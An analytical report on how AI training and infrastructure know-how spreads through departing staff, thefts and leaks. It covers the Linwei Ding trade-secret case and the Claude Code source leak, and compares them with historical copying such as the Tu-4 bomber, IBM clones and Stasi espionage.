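In April 2025 OpenAI published a recorded conversation about training GPT-4.5, a project that had involved hundreds of people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who had led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pre-training, guessed five to ten people. A participant added that just knowing someone else has done something makes it much easier.

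Paino's estimate is for a team that has OpenAI's code, data and clusters, and five departing engineers couldn't rebuild GPT-4 without those resources. But it shows how few people have to leave for a rival to have a competent core team. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021. They included Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. Anthropic publicly released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. The founders also needed investors' money and a lot of chips, but they didn't have to discover how to train a large language model.

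Researchers also move between countries. Yao Shunyu, an OpenAI researcher who worked on AI agents, joined the Chinese company Tencent in 2025 and became its chief AI scientist. DeepSeek depended less on such moves. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, studied the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. DeepSeek's researchers gained the ability to understand and use outside know-how mainly at Chinese universities and by running the company's own clusters.

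Companies have limited ways to stop employees from leaving. California, home to most of the leading American developers, doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. An employer can sue over stolen secrets but generally can't stop a former employee from using general skills, and the difference between the two is hard to police. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered human routes, including casual conversations and conference talks, highly feasible for every kind of attacker they studied.

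xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, got a quick court order against a former engineer accused of copying its files, but a series of departures to the same competitor was not enough for it to pursue the competitor. In August 2025 xAI sued the engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential material about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there. In September xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited xAI's staff to get source code and knowledge of how xAI built its data centres. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged anyone to take secrets, or that the new employees had used them there. The judge allowed xAI to amend the complaint.

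Under the official comment on the model trade-secrets law that nearly every US state has adopted, protection also extends to the results of expensive research showing that a process doesn't work. This is hard to enforce, because an engineer who remembers that a method failed will not propose it at the new company, which leaves no file or line of code as evidence.

### What companies don't write down

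Very good instructions for training a model are now public. *The Smol Training Playbook*, which Hugging Face published in 2025, describes in more than 200 pages how the company trained SmolLM3, including its experiments, settings and some of its mistakes. Early in the main run, SmolLM3 was performing worse than the company's older, smaller model. The team traced the problem to bugs in its own software and restarted the run. Meta's OPT logbook is rougher but records what the engineers tried each day.

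Public guides still leave out much of what a frontier company knows. The open projects that describe their failures usually train much smaller models, so they don't reveal which methods fail only at large scale. Companies say little about their reinforcement-learning tasks or data filters. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that an improvement may not spread because a company keeps it secret, or because it depends on that company's own combination of models and hardware.

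Paino's estimate implies that much of the experience is now in OpenAI's unpublished code, data and records. This is evidence against the view, held by some people in the field, that the decisive knowledge exists only in researchers' heads. The records should also include many failed experiments, because a company that tests hundreds of ideas needs to know which ones it has already tried.

More of the know-how is tacit when the problem is new. DeepSeek wrote custom communication code for V3 to cope with the H800's slow links. No American recipe would have contained that code, because American companies had chips with faster links. A rival with unusual hardware needs people who can invent such solutions, and it is easier to find them among engineers who have already run large training jobs, at DeepSeek or elsewhere, than to train them with a stolen manual.

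## Thefts and leaks of AI infrastructure secrets

The fullest public record of stolen infrastructure know-how comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, who joined Google in 2019 and worked on its data-centre software. Over about a year from May 2022, Ding moved 1,255 internal documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors identified 105 of them as trade secrets, covering almost everything between the chip and the cluster. The trial also revealed how Ding and his partners in China planned to use such knowledge. Leaks from AMD, Nvidia and Anthropic involved less, but enough time has passed to look for effects on their competitors.

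### What Ding took

The U.S. Department of Justice charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 it expanded the case and sorted the secrets into seven categories. The last column of the table matches each category to the factors in the formula for effective compute.

| Category | What the documents covered | Factors they could raise |
|---|---|---|
| TPU internals | Instruction sets, protocols and specifications for the chip's four main components | Peak speed; utilisation, for anyone writing kernels for the chip |
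| TPU systems | Design, performance and operation of the chips, machines and linked systems | Peak speed, utilisation |
| TPU software | Designs for software that manages each chip, handles communication between chips and assigns them to jobs | Utilisation, goodput |
| GPU systems | Google's own machines and networks for the GPUs it buys | Utilisation, goodput |
| GPU software | Designs for software that handles communication between GPUs and assigns them to jobs | Utilisation, goodput |
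| Network-card hardware | Specifications for a Google-designed part of its SmartNIC, a network card that takes over work from a server's main processor | Utilisation |
| Network-card software | Designs for the software that runs Google's fast networking on that card | Utilisation |

The documents Ding took could help a rival mainly with utilisation and goodput. They would not help it make more chips, because he took no manufacturing know-how, or raise its algorithmic efficiency, because the charges cover no training recipes. The charges don't cover model weights either.

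Most of the documents also described hardware that a Chinese start-up would not have. Three categories covered TPUs, and two covered a network card with a component Google designed. The two GPU categories were more useful, because Google buys its GPUs from another company and a rival might obtain the same ones.

The software categories list design documents, not source code. An engineer can learn from a design document which parts a system has, how they fit together, and perhaps why its designers rejected the alternatives. A rival would still have to write the code and find the bugs that appear only when it runs on thousands of chips. But a good design may carry over to different hardware, which is rarely true of finely tuned kernels.

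The GPU documents would have saved a Chinese computing centre about nine months if they had helped it raise its utilisation from 25% to 45% and its goodput from 70% to 90%, and if it couldn't get more chips. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the centre's engineers could turn the designs into working software without help from anyone who had run the original.

### The plan to copy Google's platform

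Ding began talking to a recruiter in China in 2020. Meituan, which later trained LongCat-2.0 on Chinese chips, turned him down because he lacked experience in GPU research and development, according to messages quoted by The Wire China. Technical staff at another company worried that Google's infrastructure was so self-contained that Google employees might not adapt well elsewhere. At least two employers saw experience with Google's systems as less transferable than Ding did.

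In 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. That August its chairman, Yuan Ye, asked him to tell the software team about Google's internal document library, and asked whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but did not cover a person's knowledge after they left the job. He was only partly right, because US law also protects trade secrets that a former employee remembers.

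By February 2023 the two men were discussing a plan to buy many AI chips, preferably Nvidia's A100 or H100, and build a supercomputer for training language models. The US had restricted exports of both chips to China a few months earlier. The plan depended on getting chips, which none of Ding's documents could help with.

In April they tried to raise $5 million to $8 million to build a cluster management system, the kind of orchestration software Ding had seen at Google. They met IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures, but none invested. Sinovation said the pitch left out many technical points and needed more implementation detail. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for such detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If they are right, he wanted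 the files at least partly to make his pitch more convincing.

Ding left Rongshu that month and set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which had two full-time employees and one part-time employee besides him. In November 2023 he sent colleagues a document about Google's platform of ten thousand accelerator cards. The document said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" and then develop a version suited to China. He presented the idea that month at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up investor. On one slide, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a platform of that size.

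This claim was sales talk. In 2024 ByteDance and DeepSeek both published accounts of their own clusters of 10,000 GPUs or more, so at least two Chinese companies had learned to build clusters of that size without Google's documents. Within a few months, a customer could have read much of what Zhisuan was offering to sell, at least for GPUs.

Ding had still found some interest. He listed an industrial park in Chongqing, the cloud company BaishanCloud and a university in Sichuan as customers that were signing contracts or already cooperating. His list of prospects included the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon. MiraclePlus took 7% of Zhisuan, a stake for which it normally pays $300,000. But prosecutors said the product Ding explained in the demonstration video he sent MiraclePlus was Google's technology.

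### Whether anyone built anything

There is no public evidence that Ding, Zhisuan or anyone else built anything from the documents. The Wire China reports that prosecutors did not show that Ding had passed the documents to anybody or opened them after uploading them. He downloaded them to his own laptop in December 2023. The FBI seized his devices on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

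According to one of the prosecutors, the government's expert witnesses testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use the 105 documents to replicate the system, or even parts of it.

Both may be partly right. A team that knows which design works can skip much of the exploration but may still need hundreds of engineers to reproduce it. Zhisuan's $300,000 would probably not have paid for a single server with eight of Nvidia's best chips. With so few resources, the company could hardly have tested the designs, let alone improved them.

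Bigger companies could have done more with the files. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that prosecutors said some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which design their own accelerators. Both have the staff and money to use such documents, but they also have a great deal to lose in an American court. A large Chinese chip designer would have had less to fear from a lawsuit. It might have saved some months on particular problems, such as how to link thousands of chips, although its engineers would already have known much of the rest.

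### Secrecy and value in court

Information counts as a trade secret in US law only if it is secret, its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, and it has economic value because others don't know it. *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Ding's lawyers disputed all three points. They said Google had already disclosed much of the technology in patents and its staff had labelled even a cartoon "Confidential". They also argued that the value came from the billions Google had spent on its data centres, and compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle.

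In its closing argument, the defence added that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents. According to the indictment, only employees whose duties related to the secrets had access to them. The two accounts could be true of different documents, and the jury had to mark on its verdict which ones it considered stolen trade secrets.

On 29 January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after about three hours. But Ding's lawyers wrote that it had found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets unproved, leaving 15 proved, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial in US trade secret case* (2026). The figure of 112 may be the 105 documents plus the seven categories, each taken as a whole.

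A page that 160,000 colleagues can read may not legally count as secret, though it could still help a rival's engineer in Shanghai who has never seen Google's internal site. But prosecutors presumably chose the strongest 105 of 1,255 documents, and the jury accepted only a small share of those 105. The 14,000 pages cited in most accounts of the case are therefore a poor measure of what Google lost.

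Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files.

### What economic-espionage law requires

Prosecutors charged Ding twice for each of the seven categories, once with theft of trade secrets and once with economic espionage. The theft counts, under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, required proof that Ding intended someone other than Google to profit from the secrets, and that he knew or intended that this would harm Google. The espionage counts, under section 1831, required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent working for one. Each theft count carries a maximum sentence of ten years, and each espionage count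 carries a maximum of 15.

Section 1831 can apply even if the foreign government didn't know about the theft. Chhabria ruled before the trial that it covers thefts no government sponsored, and that the thief need not have disclosed the secrets to anyone, according to Courthouse News Service's *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The benefit to the government can be strategic or reputational as well as economic. But even before the trial, Chhabria called it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help the Chinese state rather than help himself through an opportunity the state was offering.

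In late 2023 Ding applied to a Shanghai talent programme, writing that he would help China to have computing infrastructure on a par with the international level. Prosecutors also had evidence that he intended to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and research on custom chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

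The timing was a problem for prosecutors because Ding made his main uploads between May 2022 and April 2023, while the evidence about state bodies dated from September 2023 and later. They argued that he committed the crime again that December, when he copied the same files from his cloud account to his laptop. Chhabria said he didn't understand how moving files that Ding had already stolen could be another theft, according to Courthouse News Service's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

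On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding intended "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The acquittal depended on Ding's intentions, so it doesn't settle how useful the files would have been to a Chinese company.

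On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Both are far below the maximum of $250,000 per count. Because restitution repays a victim's losses, the small sum suggests that the theft caused Google little measurable loss.

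On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company and three related partnerships, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). At Ding's trial, prosecutors had argued that he deceived MiraclePlus, among others, partly by inventing a reference from a Google vice-president. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that Beijing strongly objected to the sanctions.

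Sanctions can make investors more careful about where a founder's technology comes from, but they can't take back know-how. The State Department's announcement described what Ding had promised to replicate but didn't identify anything Zhisuan had made. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Graphics-chip files from AMD and Nvidia

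Two earlier thefts from chip companies happened long enough ago for any effects to have appeared. In March 2020 AMD disclosed that someone had contacted it the previous December, claiming to have test files for some of its current and future graphics products. The person had posted some of the files online. AMD said it believed the stolen material was not central to the competitiveness or security of its products. The person who held the files said they were source code for three chips, including the one for Microsoft's next Xbox console, and valued them at $100 million.

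An experienced chip designer could have used such files to check its own circuits or to learn about features AMD had not yet announced. Nvidia and Intel, the most likely candidates, had their own designs and good reasons to avoid stolen ones. AMD released the new chips later in 2020, and nobody has shown that a competitor used the files. The files were for gaming chips, and AMD's AI accelerators come from a separate line of designs, so the files would have been little help to a rival that wanted to train models.

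In February 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ attacked Nvidia and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed that the attackers had stolen employees' passwords and some proprietary information. The group published source code for DLSS, software that uses a neural network to sharpen the images in games. It demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source and remove a limit on using its gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency.

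The group also threatened to publish complete chip files for recent gaming GPUs, though there is no sign that it did. Samsung made those chips, so the layouts would have been usable only in Samsung's factory.

Criminals were the quickest to use what leaked, signing malicious programs with Nvidia's stolen certificates so that Windows would treat the programs as Nvidia's own. The effect on competitors is much harder to find. AMD announced a new version of its rival to DLSS the following month, but that version used no neural network, so Nvidia's code would have been little help.

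In May 2022 Nvidia published the source code for part of its Linux driver, which came close to meeting one of the hackers' demands. But such a release takes a long time to prepare, and nobody has shown that the attack prompted it. Nvidia went on to dominate the market for AI chips in the boom that followed ChatGPT. Demand was so strong that it could have hidden a small loss to a competitor, but not a large one.

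### The source code of Claude Code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. The new version it published included a file from which anyone could reconstruct the source, roughly half a million lines. Anthropic confirmed the leak, blamed a human error in packaging, and said it had exposed no customer data or passwords.

Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer, where it selects the files and instructions the model sees, carries out the commands the model writes, and returns the results. A better program of this kind can help the same model finish more tasks, so the leak was useful to any company selling a coding agent. But it contained no weights, kernels, orchestration software or training recipe, and would not raise any of the five factors in effective compute.

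Anyone could use the code immediately, and many people did. Anthropic had copies removed from GitHub, while other developers published versions rewritten in other programming languages. People who read the code also found a feature that adds fake tools to the model's instructions, which would spoil the data of a competitor recording Claude's work for distillation. A competitor that learned of this feature could filter out the fake tools.

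The leak probably helped rivals only modestly. OpenAI and Google had already released the source code of their own command-line coding agents, so rivals had good examples to study. Anthropic also updates Claude Code so often that the leaked version would soon have been out of date. No competitor has credited the leak with an improvement, though one that benefited would be unlikely to say so.

### The recorder at OpenAI

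In the most recent case, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a meeting room that executives used at the company's San Francisco offices. OpenAI's staff found the device on 30 September 2026, and police arrested the engineer on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial, also before Chhabria, is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*).

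OpenAI said it had found no proof that he took source code or customer data. Prosecutors have said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family but have not charged him with espionage. There is no public evidence that a recording reached a competitor or a government.

A recording of executives could reveal which research had worked, how many chips the company had ordered or when it planned to release a model, though it would be a poor source of kernels or chip designs. Even a short conversation could be valuable to a rival with its own researchers and cluster. Whether this device captured any such information has yet to be determined at trial.

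### Thefts that stay hidden

The cases that become public are probably the least successful. Google suspended Ding's network access after someone outside the company told it about the talk he gave in Beijing to find investors. The people who took AMD's and Nvidia's files announced themselves because they wanted something in return. An engineer who quietly moved to an established company and used stolen designs there would have no reason to attract attention.

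The public record could be heavily skewed toward thefts by people who needed publicity. Suppose ten thefts were by such people and ten were by people who didn't need it. If nine of the first group and one of the second became known, nine of the ten known cases would involve the people least able to use what they took. The theft of Samsung's memory recipe looks like a rare exception, because CXMT, the alleged recipient, was well equipped to use it.

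Victims may also keep thefts secret. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to the New York Times's sources. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, and the newspaper broke the story in July 2024. Until then, outsiders trying to explain a competitor's progress would not have known about the leak.

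A successful theft could still show up in a rival's results if the rival improved faster than its own work could explain. There is little public evidence of this for cluster software. ByteDance and Alibaba explained how their engineers had raised goodput, as one would expect if they did the work themselves. Companies publish less about how they got their results with chip designs and training recipes, so outsiders would find it harder to notice a stolen idea.

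## What copying and espionage achieved in earlier technologies

Older cases of copying and theft are easier to judge than recent ones because governments have opened archives, lawsuits have ended, and enough time has passed to see how the copiers fared. The examples come from aircraft, computers, lasers and nuclear weapons, and some of the copying was legal.

### The Tu-4 bomber

In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another, and kept a third intact for reference.

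Soviet engineers copying Boeing's B-29 bomber still had to redo a lot of the engineering. Boeing had used aluminium sheet with thicknesses in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled it in millimetres, so for each part the engineers chose the nearest metric thickness and recalculated the strength. They didn't copy the engines, because a Soviet design bureau had been working on a similar one since the late 1930s, starting from an American engine that Soviet factories built under licence.

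The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947. Even with complete aircraft to study, Tupolev took just under two years from order to first flight, about as long as Boeing had taken with the original. But Boeing had already built large numbers of four-engined bombers, while the Soviet Union had made fewer than 100 of its own main type, the Pe-8.

The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, entered service in 1949, five years after the original, when the US was already testing jet bombers. Soviet factories built 847 of them, and in 1951 one dropped an atomic bomb in a test. The work also helped Tupolev's later designs. The Tu-85, developed from the Tu-4, had nearly twice its range, but the government cancelled it in favour of a faster bomber.

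### The Soviet bloc and IBM's System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Most Soviet computers couldn't run one another's programs. Soviet economists proposed a unified series in 1966, and planners decided to base it on IBM's design. Some prominent Soviet computer scientists objected and wanted to build on a domestic machine, such as the BESM or the Minsk.

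Copying IBM's computers was attractive because a machine that obeyed the same instructions could run programs that IBM and its customers had spent years writing. IBM's manuals described those instructions, and smugglers brought a System/360 into East Germany through Poland. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) reports that East German experts had acquired and reverse engineered more than a dozen computers by 1970, and by 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

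The first machines in the Soviet bloc's unified series, copied from IBM's System/360, came out in 1972, two years after IBM had announced the System/360's successor. The bloc then copied the successor too. It eventually built more than 15,000 computers in the series, compared with 355 of the BESM-6, the best-known native design. Copying gave Soviet offices and factories far more computers and a large stock of programs, but it kept the series years behind IBM, because designers who had promised to run IBM's programs couldn't start on a new generation until they knew what IBM had changed.

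The effect of copying on native design is harder to measure. The BESM-6 reached about a million instructions a second in 1968, close to the faster System/360 models. Soviet factories made it for 19 years, which suggests that its designers lacked the money or parts to replace it quickly. More money might not have been enough, because poor Soviet chips held back both copied and native machines.

### Hitachi and IBM's workbooks

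Hitachi knew much more about IBM's computers when it tried to get the company's secrets. It had sold machines that ran System/360 programs since 1965, starting from designs by its American partner RCA, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *HITAC 8000 Series*. Hitachi began work in 1971 on a new line to match IBM's next generation and announced the first model in 1974, according to the museum's *HITAC M Series*.

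Hitachi's difficulty was timing, because a maker of compatible computers normally had to wait for IBM's new machine, buy one, take it apart and design a cheaper equivalent. That could take three or four years, according to *The Japanese Conspiracy* (Bentley, 1989), in which a congresswoman reads from a polemical book by Marvin Wolf.

In 1981 Hitachi obtained ten of IBM's 27 secret workbooks on its new 308X computers. One of Hitachi's engineers then asked an American consultant for the rest. The consultant, who had worked at IBM for 21 years, alerted the company, and the FBI set up a fake consulting firm to sell Hitachi more material. Hitachi had paid $622,000 by the time of the arrests in June 1982, according to Time's *Hitachi pleads guilty*.

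The payments included $250,000 to get a program early and illegally, when Hitachi could have bought it openly for $100,000 a few months later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spy charges strain US-Japan relations* reported that companies like Hitachi would need six months to a year to adapt their computers to IBM's next operating system. A consultant to Japanese companies told the newspaper that Hitachi seemed to want compatibility more than technology.

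Hitachi pleaded guilty in February 1983 and paid a $10,000 fine. In a settlement with IBM, it returned the documents and agreed that for five years IBM could inspect its new computers before they went on sale. It never admitted using the secrets in its products. In March 1985, a month after IBM had shown its own new models, Hitachi's American distributor unveiled two Hitachi-made computers and said they performed about as well (Los Angeles Times, *Two IBM-compatible computers were unveiled*). IBM could still inspect Hitachi's machines then, so the quick response probably came from Hitachi's own engineers, who had become good at following IBM, rather than from stolen documents.

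IBM's competitor Fujitsu got much of what it needed by investing in people. Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of IBM's System/360, left in 1970 to start his own company, and Fujitsu later bought 24% of it. According to Bentley, by 1974 Fujitsu had a computer that ran IBM's software twice as fast as IBM's own machine. In 1979, Fujitsu overtook IBM in the Japanese market.

Fujitsu hired IBM's chief architect but still depended on IBM's programs, and it needed to know exactly how each new version would behave. In 1982 IBM accused Fujitsu of illegally copying an operating system, and in the settlement Fujitsu agreed to pay $833 million to use the software (Time, *Intellectual Property*). It also agreed to pay an annual fee until 1997 and received limited access to IBM's code.

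### The IBM PC's start-up software

IBM built its first personal computer, released in 1981, mostly from parts anybody could buy. Intel sold the processor and Microsoft sold the operating system to other companies as well. The main obstacle to making an exact equivalent was the BIOS, a small built-in program that started the computer and let other programs use the keyboard, screen and disks.

IBM had printed the entire BIOS code in a manual, so competitors didn't need to steal it, but copyright barred them from reusing it. Compaq, a new company in Texas, used a clean-room method. One group of engineers studied IBM's BIOS and wrote down what it did in response to each request. Programmers who had never seen IBM's code then wrote a new BIOS from that description. The work cost about $1 million.

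Compaq began selling its computer in early 1983, about a year and a half after IBM's, and sold more than 50,000 in the first year. IBM took legal action against Corona and Eagle, two competitors that had copied its code more directly, and both agreed to stop. In 1984 Phoenix began selling a clean-room BIOS to any manufacturer that wanted one. In 1986 Compaq released a computer with Intel's newest processor several months before IBM did.

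The clean-room method worked because other programs depended only on the interface (the requests a program could make and the answers it got back), so Compaq's internal code could be quite different. The method didn't protect manufacturers against patents, though. Tech Monitor reported that Dell later agreed to pay IBM royalties, including on compatible machines it had already sold.

Nvidia's CUDA also has a public interface that competitors can imitate. But a new BIOS only had to return correct results at a reasonable speed, while a converted CUDA kernel also needs tuning that isn't described in the interface.

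### What East German spies were worth

Measuring how much espionage helps on average requires data on many cases. Glitz and Meyersson had unusually good data because the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept an electronic record of the scientific and technical material it received from abroad. The record, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the source's code name and keywords for each.

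Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match the items to 16 industrial sectors. For each sector, they calculated total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, in both Germanys. They then tested whether the gap narrowed more in sectors where the Stasi had recently received more material. In simplified form, they estimated:

**Change in gap over three years = b × (items received ÷ East German output) + effect of own research + effect of initial gap + sector and year effects**

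The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, so a negative *b* means that espionage narrowed it. The estimated *b* was −0.049. A sector with a one-standard-deviation larger inflow closed the gap by about 6.9 percentage points more over three years.

The Stasi might have spied hardest in sectors where it expected the gap to change anyway. To reduce that problem, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the test using only differences in spying that came from informants already active in 1970, and then using differences caused by productive informants dropping out. Both tests gave larger effects than the original one. Glitz and Meyersson also found no convincing effect on the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the Stasi's material.

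For East Germany as a whole, the gain from espionage was modest. In 1989 West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry, and an earlier version of Glitz and Meyersson's paper implies that the ratio would have been about 3.1 without espionage. The later version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), estimates that East German productivity relative to the West's would have been 13.3% lower without espionage, compared with about 6% in the earlier version. The estimated effect more than doubled between versions, so its size is uncertain.

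Electronics and computers accounted for more than 100,000 of the items. West German productivity in that sector rose from 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989, and would have reached about 6.6 times without espionage. So spying slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West but couldn't reverse it.

The East German optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip in November 1986, and sources delivered the technology and a finished chip in 1988. By then, Japanese companies had been selling such chips for about two years. East Germany presented its own version that September but never made it in large numbers.

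Espionage worked best where East German industry was already close to the West's level. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, the same inflow of material narrowed the gap about six times as much as in the quarter with the second-largest gaps. Where the gaps were largest, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that engineers in the stronger industries were better able to use what they received, an ability known as absorptive capacity.

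Most of the benefit came from a small share of the material. Stasi evaluators rated 2.8% of the items they assessed as "very valuable", and those had by far the largest effect per item. But items with low ratings also had a significant effect, while the much larger middle group had none. Either the evaluators sometimes misjudged the material or the estimates are noisy.

Espionage also replaced some of East Germany's own research, since sectors that received more stolen material later applied for fewer patents. In Glitz and Meyersson's simulation, extra patenting would have made up for about a quarter of the productivity that East Germany would have lost without its spies. Spying still cost very little compared with its benefit, which they put at about 4.6 billion euros. The foreign intelligence service's yearly operating budget was in the tens of millions of marks, although that probably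 leaves out much of the cost.

### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that late starters can no longer catch up cheaply by copying advanced weapons, contrary to what political scientists used to assume. Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships in service within about four years. China has had far more trouble building jet fighters to rival America's, despite years of cyber-espionage.

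Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are hard to copy because they have become vastly more complex. A fighter's engine, radar, software and airframe all affect one another, so a small change to one can cause trouble in the others. Stolen drawings give the shapes of the parts, but the copier still has to make them precisely enough and get them to work together. That takes factories, laboratories and staff nearly as advanced as the original maker's. They conclude that imitation no longer saves time or money.

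That conclusion is probably too strong if it means that theft brings no benefit. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission in 2014, credits China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing and to access to foreign components and technology through both trade and espionage. On that account, stolen designs became useful once Chinese factories could build them. This is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's point about industrial capacity, but it means that a country with that capacity can gain a good deal from theft.

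### Knowledge that documents leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a much simpler machine, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Building one cost between £500 and £2,000, and an experienced builder could finish the simplest version in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build one, and later at five in North America.

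None of the researchers interviewed had built a working laser using only written sources, even when these included internal reports. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that had one, or by hiring someone who had worked there. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins later explained a common cause of failure. A builder working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor, which stores the electrical charge, on the bench, but that made the wire to the laser too long for it to work. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the laser, so they built one too.

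Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for shaping the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, which worked.

The original builders often did not know which details mattered, so they couldn't have written them all down. But someone who has found the problem with the wire can explain it in one sentence. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although the first laboratory to follow it still telephoned its authors to check the measurements. Much of what seems to be tacit knowledge has just not been written down yet, and people can write down more of it as they come to understand the machine. This can take a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how Western scientists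 needed about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses.

Drawing on the historical record and designers' recollections, MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Even with the old documents, a later government would have to reinvent some of what the designers had known.

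In 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy four years later, in August 1949, whereas Los Alamos had gone from opening to its first test in a little over two years. Comparing these times overstates the role of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union first had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, which probably took longer than the design work.

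An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests that bomb design was not the main obstacle. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design a bomb using only public information, as Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts. They produced a credible design, but they didn't have to make the plutonium or build the bomb.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

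Sceptics of espionage have good evidence that copying is slower and more expensive than it looks. But the Tu-4, a copy of the B-29, gave the Soviet Union a bomber it had been unable to build, and East German electronics would have fallen further behind without spies. The cases also mostly concern physical objects, and no copy of the B-29 was identical to the original. A program can be copied exactly, and the copy will run the same way on the same kind of computer, without problems like the long wire or the metric aluminium.

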